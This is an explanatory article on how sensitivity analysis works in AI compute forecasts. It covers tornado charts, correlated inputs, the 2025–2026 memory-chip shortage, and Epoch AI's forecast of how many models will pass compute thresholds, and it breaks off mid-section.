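# Sensitivity analysis of AI compute forecasts: varying one input at a time and varying inputs together

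## What a compute forecast contains and what a sensitivity band shows

In AI, compute means the chips that developers use to train and run their models, and the arithmetic those chips carry out. A compute forecast is an estimate of how much compute will exist at some later date, or how much a developer will put into a single model. Forecasters build the estimate from uncertain inputs that they can judge separately, such as company spending, chip prices and available electricity. To learn how much an input matters, they usually vary it alone between a low and a high value and record how far the forecast shifts. These tests take little effort and are easy to read, but they can mislead, especially when the inputs tend to move together.

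AI developers have a commercial interest in these forecasts because they commit money to chips, buildings and power before they know how much they will need. The forecasts also matter to governments because, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compute both drives AI progress and offers a possible tool for governing it. A count by country helps a government judge its competitive position, and the trend in power needs helps with planning the electrical grid. By their figures, the compute behind notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so a one-year error in timing makes the forecast quantity wrong by a factor of four or five.

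### How forecasters count compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute. An analyst can count the operations that the model's design and training data require, or multiply training time by the number of processors, their peak FLOP/s and their utilization rate, which is the share of peak speed that they reach in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes much of the public data on AI compute, gives 30–50% as the typical utilization rate for large training runs.

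Analysts often measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI released its data in January 2026, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total above 15 million H100e, requiring over 10 gigawatts of power. The unit is based on chip specifications, which can differ from real performance. An index from November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips when comparing hardware that runs finished models.

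### Products and minimums

Most compute forecasts take one of two forms, or combine them. The first is a product:

training compute = (spending ÷ price per chip) × performance per chip × running time

The bracketed part of the formula gives the number of chips. Epoch AI uses it to estimate how many TPUs Google has bought. It works out what Google paid Broadcom, its TPU supplier, and divides that by an estimated price per chip. Growth rates multiply in the same way. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew about 2.5-fold a year.

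The second form is a minimum. A data centre needs chips, money and power, and the scarcest of them sets its size. Pilz and colleagues projected that on current trends the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. They judged that industry could probably supply the chips and the money, and that power was the most likely obstacle. Their figures imply 4.5 kilowatts per chip, so an owner who could secure only 6 gigawatts could run at most about 1.3 million chips. Power would then be the binding constraint, because a larger budget would not increase that number.

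### Moving one input at a time

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the analyst sets every input to its central value, moves one to its minimum and then its maximum, records the output each time, and resets that input before moving the next. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, write that part of the method's appeal is that any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. They also suggest that analysts may avoid moving all the inputs together because the results could span an inconveniently wide range. The method is also common well outside AI. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed more than 100 articles on the valuation of flexible investments and found that they relied heavily on it.

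A small product model with invented round numbers shows the steps. A developer plans to spend $2.5 billion on chips at $25,000 each and to train one model for 90 days. The $25,000 is realistic: it is the average that Epoch AI derives from Nvidia's statement that it sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion. Performance stays fixed at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, which is 40% utilization of a peak of 10¹⁵. The central forecast is therefore 100,000 chips running for 7.8 million seconds, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Moving the three remaining inputs one at a time gives these sensitivity bands:

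| Input | Low | High | Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Top of band ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1.25 billion | $5 billion | 1.6 to 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Running time | 60 days | 135 days | 2.1 to 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Price per chip | $20,000 | $31,250 | 2.5 to 3.9 | 1.6 |

In a tornado chart, each band is a horizontal bar, ordered from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, and a vertical line marks the central forecast. The table already lists the bands in that order. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) describes a procedure in which the analyst picks the low and high values by judgment. What the chart can mean depends heavily on how those values are chosen.

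### Why a bar is long

The length of a bar depends on the elasticity of the output, which is the percentage change in the output per one percent change in the input, and on the width of the range the analyst tried. In the example, the elasticity is 1 for spending and for running time, and −1 for price when the change is small. Spending is at the top only because its range runs from half the central value to double, while the price range extends by a factor of 1.25 in either direction. With the same model, an analyst who tried prices from $10,000 to $62,500 would put price first, with a band spanning a factor of 6.3.

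The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned risk assessors in its *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), a manual for work on hazardous waste sites, that elasticity cannot rank the factors in the numerator of a product, because each has an elasticity of exactly 1. The agency instead scores each input by multiplying its elasticity by its relative spread (its standard deviation divided by its mean, for instance). In the manual's example, a model of health risk from contaminated water and soil, the number of days of exposure per year has the highest elasticity, 1.00, but a spread of only 0.13. The amount of tap water people drink has an elasticity of 0.87 and a spread of 0.58, so it scores almost four times as high. The number of years of exposure has the largest spread, 2.21, but scores zero because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

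An input with a narrow range can also have a long bar if its elasticity is high. Growth rates are the standard example because they compound. Pilz and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7 for the yearly growth factor in supercomputer performance, a difference of only about 12%. Over five years, performance grows 80-fold at the low end and 143-fold at the high end. The elasticity is 5 because the growth factor is raised to the fifth power.

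How a forecaster can shorten the longest bar depends on why it is long. If the input's range is wide, better data on that input may help. If the elasticity is high, even good data may leave a lot of uncertainty, and changing the model's structure could help more. Readers can't tell which cause applies if the chart omits its input ranges. The York Health Economics Consortium, in *Univariate / one-way sensitivity analysis* (2016), asks analysts to justify their extreme values with a review of the evidence, or with an expert's opinion where evidence is lacking.

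### Logarithms, intervals and simulation

Compute forecasts contain many quantities that may be off by a factor of two or ten, and ranges this wide are easier to read on a logarithmic scale. Halving the spending in the example removes 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while doubling it adds 3.1 × 10²⁶, so on an ordinary scale the bar looks lopsided even though the range extends by the same factor in both directions. On a logarithmic scale, equal factors take up equal distances, so the two halves of the bar match. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM). The natural midpoint of a range on this scale is the geometric mean, the square root of low times high, which Epoch AI lists beside its low and high chip prices. Logarithms also turn products into sums, so the lengths of the three bands can be added. They are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.19 OOM, for a total of 1.15 OOM, or a factor of 14, between the forecast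 with all three inputs at their least favourable values and the forecast with all three at their most favourable.

The bars don't show how likely those two extremes are. Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. Forecasters commonly use Monte Carlo simulation for uncertainty analysis. They give each input a probability distribution, then draw a random value for every input and calculate the output, repeating the draw and calculation thousands of times. The results form a distribution. Its median has half of the results on either side, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

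If the ranges in the table are 90% intervals, each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the inputs are independent, the simulation gives a median of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a 90% interval of 1.4 to 7.2 × 10²⁶. This interval is wider than the longest single bar. It is much narrower than the full span of 0.8 to 11.7 × 10²⁶ because three independent inputs seldom reach their extremes in the same draw.

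Epoch AI reports its chip counts in the same way, and most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, but in February Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. A model that Epoch AI built from data-centre evidence gives a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which only just includes Amazon's figure.

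### Interaction and correlation

Inputs can be linked in two ways that people often confuse. One is interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Interaction is a property of the model, so it would be present even if the forecaster knew every input exactly. With 100,000 chips, doubling the running time from 90 to 180 days adds 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 200,000 chips, the same extra days add twice as much. If the model simply multiplies its inputs, the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, because doubling the time always adds 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the model takes the minimum of several limits, the interaction remains on any scale, because more money buys more compute when money is the binding constraint but none when power is.

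Two inputs are correlated in a forecaster's uncertainty when learning the value of one changes what the forecaster should expect of the other. The EPA gives the example of body weight and skin area. An assessor who holds weight at its average and varies skin area from its minimum to its maximum is testing combinations that hardly anyone has. Chip budgets and chip prices may be correlated too, as when a shortage raises prices while buyers compete to spend more.

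*A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) gives a formula that separates interaction from correlation. The output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + αx₁x₂, where α is the strength of the interaction between the inputs x₁ and x₂. Their correlation, ρ, is a property of the inputs and not a term in the model, so either α or ρ can be zero when the other is not. With no interaction, and with both inputs scaled to a variance of 1, the variance of the output is β₁² + β₂² + 2ρβ₁β₂. A positive correlation therefore widens the forecast when both inputs push the output in the same direction and narrows it when they push in opposite directions.

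Forecasters do not always state whether they assume their inputs are correlated. Epoch AI did so when it estimated the price of Nvidia's GB300 by adding a premium of 10–20% to a GB200 price of $33,000 to $42,000. It assumed that the premium and the price were uncorrelated, which gave a range of $38,000 to $49,000. If they had been perfectly correlated, the range would have been about $36,000 to $50,000. The difference is small because the premium is a minor source of uncertainty.

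The effect of correlation is larger in the training example, where spending raises compute and price lowers it. If the logarithms of spending and price have a correlation of 0.8, as might happen when strong demand raises both, the 90% interval narrows to 1.6 to 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the correlation is −0.8, as might happen when low chip prices lead developers to spend more, the interval widens to 1.2 to 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of the interval is 3.8 times the bottom in the first case and 7.0 times in the second, but the tornado chart is the same in both.

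## Chip shortages and chip prices in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, a shortage of memory chips raised the cost of AI hardware, and suppliers could not fill all their orders. Price and availability are both inputs to a compute forecast, and a buyer with a fixed budget gets less compute when either worsens. Many buyers faced high prices and unfilled orders together, a combination that is left out when an analysis varies one input at a time.

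### How memory became scarce

An AI chip package holds a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data near the processor and transfer it at high speed. Each stack consists of layers of DRAM, the working memory that phones and PCs also use. The three companies that make HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then joins the memory to the processor, a step called advanced packaging.

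Packaging was the first bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). It eased as TSMC expanded its capacity, which Epoch AI puts at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the bottleneck, even though new US export controls had shut Chinese customers out of the market, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were building more chips with more memory in each. In the second half of 2025, these four companies used nearly all the HBM that suppliers made. Advanced processor wafers were less of a constraint. Epoch AI found that the same four companies took only about 12% of them in 2025, so they could outbid phone and PC makers for more.

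The HBM market shrank briefly in early 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Demand grew faster, causing a shortage that also affected ordinary DRAM, which competes with HBM for the same production lines. In January 2026, Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported that manufacturers were moving their best lines and new capacity to memory for AI and servers, leaving less for other customers.

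The market research firm IDC does not expect the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028. According to its forecast of 2 December 2026, summarised in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), AI orders and multiyear contracts tie up roughly half of memory makers' available capacity. New plants are due in 2028, but IDC expects AI and servers to get their output first. The consulting firm Deloitte does not expect new supply until 2029 or 2030, according to GamesBeat's *RAMageddon* (2026).

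### Memory prices

The research firm TrendForce tracks quarterly changes in the contract prices that large buyers pay for memory. The table compares forecasts for DRAM with later reports of what happened. The 2025 forecasts come from Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), and the fourth-quarter result comes from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). The figures for the first half of 2026 come partly from Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026), and later figures come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*.

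| Quarter | Forecast rise in DRAM contract prices | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, then 18–23% in October | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% in January, then 90–95% in February | about 95% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% in April | 47% (IDC) or about 80% (IT之家) |
| Q3 2026 | – | about 40% |

The reported rises, multiplied together, imply that contract prices in the third quarter of 2026 were six or seven times their level a year earlier. This estimate is rough because it combines price series that may cover different products. Deloitte forecast a fourfold rise in server DRAM prices over 2026.

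The contract figures also overstate the initial rise in what buyers paid. In the last quarter of 2025, contract prices for DRAM including HBM rose 50–55%, but the average price rose by about 40% at Samsung, around 25% at SK Hynix and 17% at Micron, which had negotiated its contracts earlier. The quantity of memory shipped grew a few percent at Samsung and SK Hynix and fell about 4% at Micron, so nearly all the extra revenue that quarter came from higher prices. By the third quarter of 2026, the industry's DRAM revenue had reached $192.6 billion, 3.6 times the figure for the end of 2025, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

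TrendForce expected HBM prices to fall in 2026 because three suppliers were competing and buyers held healthy stocks. Epoch AI reports that demand instead outpaced supply and prices spiked early in the year. According to UDN's *集邦：2027年DRAM供給持續緊張 輝達評估下調Rubin Ultra HBM配置*, TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow 50–60% in 2027 but still fall short of demand, and says the industry consensus is that unit prices will rise sharply.

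### What AI buyers paid

Memory makes up a large share of an AI chip's production cost but a much smaller share of its selling price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive had announced a price of $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI also estimates that memory made up 63% of component spending across the four designers' chips at the end of 2025. If that share holds for the B200, its memory costs about $4,000. Doubling the memory price would then add 10–13% to the chip's price if Nvidia passed on the extra cost without its usual markup.

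For most of 2026, Nvidia absorbed higher costs on orders it had already accepted instead of passing them on to customers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). It expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027. New prices take effect in its next fiscal year. According to *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), in August Bloomberg put the increase at more than 15% for servers shipping in early 2027, and The Information put it at around 17%.

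Cloud companies faced higher component prices sooner. Microsoft told investors in April that higher prices for memory and other components accounted for $25 billion of its $190 billion budget. The same goods would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so the average increase was about 15%. Meta cited memory prices as one reason for raising its budget.

Developers that rent chips had less protection. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, shows that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Rents rose much more for chips with more memory. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the firm Ornn showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The H200 is an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

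Reported rental prices vary with the market sampled. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that short-notice B200 rentals rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. Digital Citizen reports a rise of less than 20% for the B200, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by the summer. Both sources report rising rents, although older chips normally get cheaper every year.

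### What they received

Buyers as a group received far more computing power than the year before. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that pace held through the shortage. There are some signs of a slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, when NVIDIA (2025) announced that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and $107.6 billion a year later. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% in a single quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips.

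Shipments still fell short of demand. On Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, interim chief executive Colette Kress described "demand far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Microsoft had warned in April that it would lack capacity through at least the end of 2026. In October it cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. An analyst quoted in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026) described the large cloud companies as "having to wait, or spend more to get in".

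None of these disclosures gives the fraction of orders that arrived. TrendForce's April 2026 forecast for Nvidia, reported in UDN's *輝達Rubin平台出貨延遲 Blackwell平台將占高階GPU出貨逾七成*, comes closest to comparing shipments with plans. TrendForce lowered its estimate of growth in high-end chip shipments only slightly, from 26.8% to about 26%. But it cut the share of Rubin, the newest generation, from 29% to 22%, partly because testing of the latest HBM was taking a long time, and it expected older Blackwell chips to fill the gap. Since each Blackwell does less computation than a Rubin, the shortfall would be larger when measured in H100e than in number of chips.

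Chip designers can also spread scarce memory over more chips. Nvidia was reportedly moving its planned Rubin Ultra from stacks of twelve DRAM layers to stacks of eight (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). According to IT之家, each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would serve 50% more chips. The H100e count would rise accordingly because it measures processing, not memory, but each chip would be less useful for models that need a lot of memory.

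The clearest evidence that price and availability worsened together comes from the Chinese rental market. In September 2026, the highest monthly rent for a server of eight H100s in the Yangtze River Delta passed 87,000 yuan for the first time. That month, a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month rental and could not find one, according to SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*.

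### A fixed budget in a shortage

A small model shows what this combination does to a forecast. A developer has a fixed budget for one type of chip and a fixed running time. If orders always arrived in full, the number of chips would be the budget divided by the price. In a shortage, only a fraction of the order arrives, and that fraction is the availability. In logarithms:

log compute = log budget + log availability − log price

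Suppose the forecaster gives the natural log of availability a standard deviation of 0.4 and the natural log of price a standard deviation of 0.3. One standard deviation is then a factor of about 1.5 for availability and 1.35 for price. The forecaster also expects high prices to come with poor availability, and so sets the correlation between the two logs at −0.6. These numbers are illustrative because there is too little public data to estimate them.

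The variance of log compute is its average squared distance from its mean. Let A stand for log availability and P for log price, with means μ_A and μ_P. The budget is fixed, so it contributes nothing, and the distance of log compute from its mean is (A − μ_A) − (P − μ_P). Its square is:

(A − μ_A)² + (P − μ_P)² − 2(A − μ_A)(P − μ_P)

Averaging the two squares gives the variances of A and P, which are σ_A² and σ_P². Averaging the product (A − μ_A)(P − μ_P) gives the covariance, which equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. The result is:

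variance of log compute = σ_A² + σ_P² − 2ρσ_Aσ_P

If the inputs are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.50. If ρ is −0.6, the covariance is −0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.072. Subtracting twice the covariance adds 0.144, which raises the variance to 0.394 and the standard deviation to 0.63. The added 0.144 comes from the two inputs jointly, and there is no single rule for assigning it to one or the other.

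A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median, which is a factor of 2.3 for the independent inputs and 2.8 for the correlated ones. If the median forecast is 100,000 chips, correlation widens the interval from 44,000–228,000 to 36,000–281,000. It also raises the chance of ending up with less than half the median from about 8% to 13.5%.

Varying one input at a time doesn't show the effect of correlation. Availability alone moves the result by a factor of 1.9 either way, and price alone by a factor of 1.6, whether or not the two are correlated. Raising price to the top of its 90% range, 64% above the median, cuts compute by 39% if availability stays at its central value. If the inputs are correlated, a forecaster who learned that prices were that high would also expect availability to be about a third lower, which brings the expected cut to 59%. The probability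 that both inputs are at least one standard deviation worse than their medians is 2.5% if they are independent and about 7% if they are correlated.

The bell curve is an approximation here, because suppliers cannot deliver more than was ordered. If the median availability is 0.5, about 4% of the draws exceed 1. Capping them would slightly lower the top of the interval and hardly affect the chance of a large shortfall.

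### When the same correlation narrows a forecast

An investor may want to forecast how much money buyers will spend on chips in total. That is the number of chips sold multiplied by the price, so the two logarithms add and the covariance term has a plus sign:

variance of log spending = σ_Q² + σ_P² + 2ρσ_Qσ_P

Q is the log of the quantity sold. It replaces availability because price would cancel out of the developer's model, in which a developer that receives 60% of its order spends 60% of its budget at any price. When fewer chips arrive, each one costs more, so the errors in quantity and price partly cancel. With standard deviations of 0.4 for quantity and 0.3 for price and a correlation of −0.6, the variance is 0.25 − 0.144 = 0.106. The standard deviation is therefore 0.33, compared with 0.50 if there were no correlation, and the 90% interval shrinks from a factor of 2.3 either way to 1.7.

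IDC expects 12.6% fewer smartphones in 2027 at an average price 16.5% higher, so the two changes nearly cancel and revenue grows by just 1.9%. Price and supply changes also moved Microsoft's budget in opposite directions, with higher component prices adding $25 billion and late deliveries later removing $5 billion.

Errors in some estimates of chip shipments are negatively correlated with errors in chip prices because analysts calculate shipments from prices. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's reported revenue by an estimated chip price, so overestimating the price leads it to underestimate the quantity. Its model gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, while Nvidia disclosed 3 million, and Epoch AI lists an overestimated price as one possible reason. Because the two errors offset each other, price times quantity stays close to reported revenue. A forecaster who takes both estimates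 from Epoch AI but samples them independently will overstate the uncertainty about spending.

Epoch AI reports that memory accounts for 63% of component spending, with a range that depends on which costs vary. Varying only the cost of memory gives 60–67%, while setting memory at one extreme and every other component at the opposite extreme gives 54–73%. The wider range would be appropriate if memory became more expensive as other components became cheaper. If a boom raised all component prices by the same proportion, memory's share would not change.

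### Supply shocks and demand booms

A correlation of −0.6 between price and quantity fits a supply shock, such as a factory closure or an export ban, which leaves fewer chips for sale and raises their price. In a demand boom, suppliers sell more chips at higher prices, so the correlation is positive.

A standard model of supply and demand shows which effect wins. Let p be the log of the price and q the log of the quantity. Buyers want q = d − ap, where d is the strength of demand and a is how strongly they cut back when prices rise. Sellers offer q = s + bp, where s is the strength of supply and b is how strongly they expand. The market settles where the two quantities match:

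p = (d − s) ÷ (a + b)

q = (as + bd) ÷ (a + b)

If demand and supply vary independently, with variances σ_d² and σ_s², the covariance of price and quantity is:

(bσ_d² − aσ_s²) ÷ (a + b)²

The correlation between price and quantity is positive when bσ_d² is larger than aσ_s². A forecaster who is mainly unsure about demand should lean towards a positive correlation, and one who is mainly unsure about supply towards a negative one. If sellers cannot increase output at all, b is zero, and a rise in demand raises the price without changing the quantity. The DRAM market came close to this at the end of 2025, when contract prices were up by about half and shipments were almost flat. Suppliers can increase output more when they have years to build plants, so the correlation should become more positive in longer-range forecasts.

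The table applies three correlations to the two forecasts, using the same standard deviations as before. In the spending column, quantity sold again replaces availability.

| Correlation with price | Compute from a fixed budget: 90% interval | Chance of less than half the median compute | Total chip spending: 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | factor of 2.8 either way | 13.5% | factor of 1.7 either way |
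| 0 | factor of 2.3 | 8% | factor of 2.3 |
| +0.6 | factor of 1.7 | 2% | factor of 2.8 |

### Which kind of shock it was

For the AI industry as a whole, demand mattered more than supply problems. Computing capacity sold, Nvidia's revenue and rental prices all rose together, which a supply shock alone would not produce. Tunguz matches the jump in rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chips in spring 2026 to the release of new models. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also traces the supply constraints to large cloud companies' demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Supply problems, including the slow testing of new HBM, held back growth but did not reverse it.

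For phone makers, the same events were a supply shock. Memory makers moved capacity to AI customers, which left less memory for phones and raised its price. Savov's *Smartphone market to shrink 13% due to memory chip crisis, says IDC* quotes the chief executive of Qualcomm, which makes phone processors, as saying, "The issue is just availability." IDC estimates that phone shipments fell 14% in 2026 while the average price rose 28.7%. Part of that rise comes from manufacturers dropping cheap models, which raises the average even if no phone changes price, as IDC's research director explained in Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

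An AI developer with a fixed budget is in much the same position as a phone maker. When its rivals spend more, chips cost more and take longer to arrive, so the negative correlation in the example is reasonable for that developer even in a demand boom. The same reasoning does not apply to a forecast of the world's total compute, because the rivals' extra chips count towards the total.

Few large AI buyers kept their budgets fixed. Fitzgerald's tally of 2026 spending plans at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October, or roughly 13–16%. Microsoft's component costs had risen by about 15%. If the other companies faced similar increases and the January plans did not already allow for them, the larger budgets mostly paid for the same equipment at higher prices. Both conditions are uncertain, and the budgets also include land and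 buildings.

In the model, an uncertain budget adds its own variance and a covariance with price. If log budget has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is independent of the other two inputs, the standard deviation of log compute rises from 0.63 to 0.70. If log budget has the same standard deviation but a correlation of +0.6 with price and none with availability, the variance of log compute is 0.394 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.054 = 0.376, and its standard deviation is 0.61. The forecast is then slightly narrower than with a known budget, because the developer tends to have more money when chips cost more. The extra money helps only while the budget, rather than the supply of chips, limits how much the developer can buy.

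Long-term contracts change the correlation between prices and deliveries again. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in late April 2026 to $390 billion in late October, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory agreements. TrendForce reports that nearly half of DRAM purchases in the last quarter of 2026 fall under contracts with price caps. A buyer with such a contract is less exposed to both high prices and missed deliveries. Buyers without one compete for the remaining supply, so forecasts for them should use wider ranges for both inputs.

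### What a forecaster could have known

By the end of October 2025 there was good evidence that memory would be scarce and expensive. TrendForce had doubled its price forecast for the quarter and said it would probably raise the forecast again. It expected the shortage to continue and explained that HBM and ordinary DRAM competed for the same capacity. In November Nvidia announced that cloud GPUs were sold out. A forecaster could have concluded from this that a developer short of chips would probably also face high prices.

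The size of the price rise was much harder to foresee. TrendForce's first forecast for the last quarter of 2025 had a midpoint of 10.5%, but prices rose by about 47.5%, ending the quarter a third higher than forecast. Its January forecast for the following quarter was also too low, by about a quarter. Both forecasts gave ranges five percentage points wide. TrendForce also got the direction of HBM prices wrong, although it noted in the same October analysis that ordinary DRAM was about to become more profitable, and that suppliers might then divert capacity from HBM or try to charge more for HBM.

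IDC's smartphone forecasts show the same difficulty. *メモリー高騰でPC市場に下振れリスク、平均価格が最大8％上昇の可能性* (Mynavi News, 2025) reported IDC's scenarios in December 2025. Two months later, *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch* (Kundu, 2026) and *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (Lamba, 2026) covered the revision.

| Date of IDC forecast | Phone shipments, 2026 | Average price, 2026 | Phone shipments, 2027 |
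|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, pessimistic case | −5.2% | +6–8% | – |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +14% | +2% |
| December 2026 | −14% | +28.7% | −12.6% |

IDC's pessimistic case combined lower shipments with higher prices, so it allowed for the two moving together. But IDC's range was far too narrow. Shipments fell almost three times as much as in that case, and prices rose about four times as much. Forecasters still disagree about 2027. The research firm Counterpoint expects a decline of 6%, about half of IDC's figure.

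The price range in the worked example would have covered the price increases that some AI buyers faced, but not all of them. Its 90% interval extends to 64% above the median. If a forecaster had expected prices to stay flat, the reported 15–17% increase for Nvidia servers and the 38% rise in one-year H100 rents would both have fallen well within that interval. But the H200's rent rose to 2.6 times its January level, more than three standard deviations above a flat forecast.

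## Epoch AI's forecast of how many models will pass compute thresholds

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". To judge how many models such a rule will cover, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number above several thresholds. The central forecast is 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, up from a single one in February 2025, xAI's Grok-3. (Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), published a month earlier, gives 45 to 148 by the end of 2028.)

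The forecast covers "notable" models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important. It counts original training runs. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so the forecast counts the two as one model.

### From six inputs to a count

The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply three inputs to get the compute of each year's largest training run: investment (the purchase cost of the chips, servers and networking), hardware price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) and the length of the run.
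2. Take the historical distribution of compute, which shows how large other models were as a fraction of the largest run. It comes from models published between 2010 and 2024, most of them far smaller than the largest.
3. Reshape that distribution so that a chosen number of models have more than 10% of the largest run's compute. The total number of models stays the same.
4. Draw as many models from the distribution as developers are expected to publish that year, and add those above the threshold to the count from earlier years.

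The fourth and fifth inputs are therefore the distribution and the number of models near the largest run, and the sixth is the total number of models per year. Epoch AI built three scenarios by changing investment and the two model numbers. These are the values for 2030:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion | 33 |
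| Notable models published that year | 68 | 162 | 310 | 4.6 |
| Models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 | 19 |
| Result: models above 10²⁶ FLOP so far | 61 | 235 | 528 | 8.7 |

The result can be larger than the number published in 2030 because it accumulates over the years.

The evidence for these values is uneven. The median scenario continues the 18% yearly growth in notable models since 2010, while the conservative one assumes linear growth of three or four models a year. Linear growth fits the data from 2010 onwards slightly better, but exponential growth is the better fit from 2000 onwards, so the gap between 68 and 162 models depends largely on the choice of curve. For the aggressive scenario, Epoch AI assumed that 18% of all notable models would be near the largest run. It chose that share mainly to agree with an earlier staff forecast of how many models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, so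 a forecast of the output helped set the range of an input.

All three inputs move in the same direction in each scenario. Epoch AI notes that low investment and few models near the frontier need not occur together, and that it combined them because together they give the lowest count. The figures of 61 and 528 are plausible extremes, and Epoch AI does not state how probable they are.

### What the one-at-a-time analysis measured

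Epoch AI moved each input in turn from its lowest to its highest value and recorded the relative change in the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. For investment and the two model numbers, the lowest and highest values were the conservative and aggressive ones. For price-performance and training time, they were the 10th and 90th percentiles. For the distribution of compute, Epoch AI compared the 2017 and 2010 distributions because their shapes were very different. Switching between them can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two.

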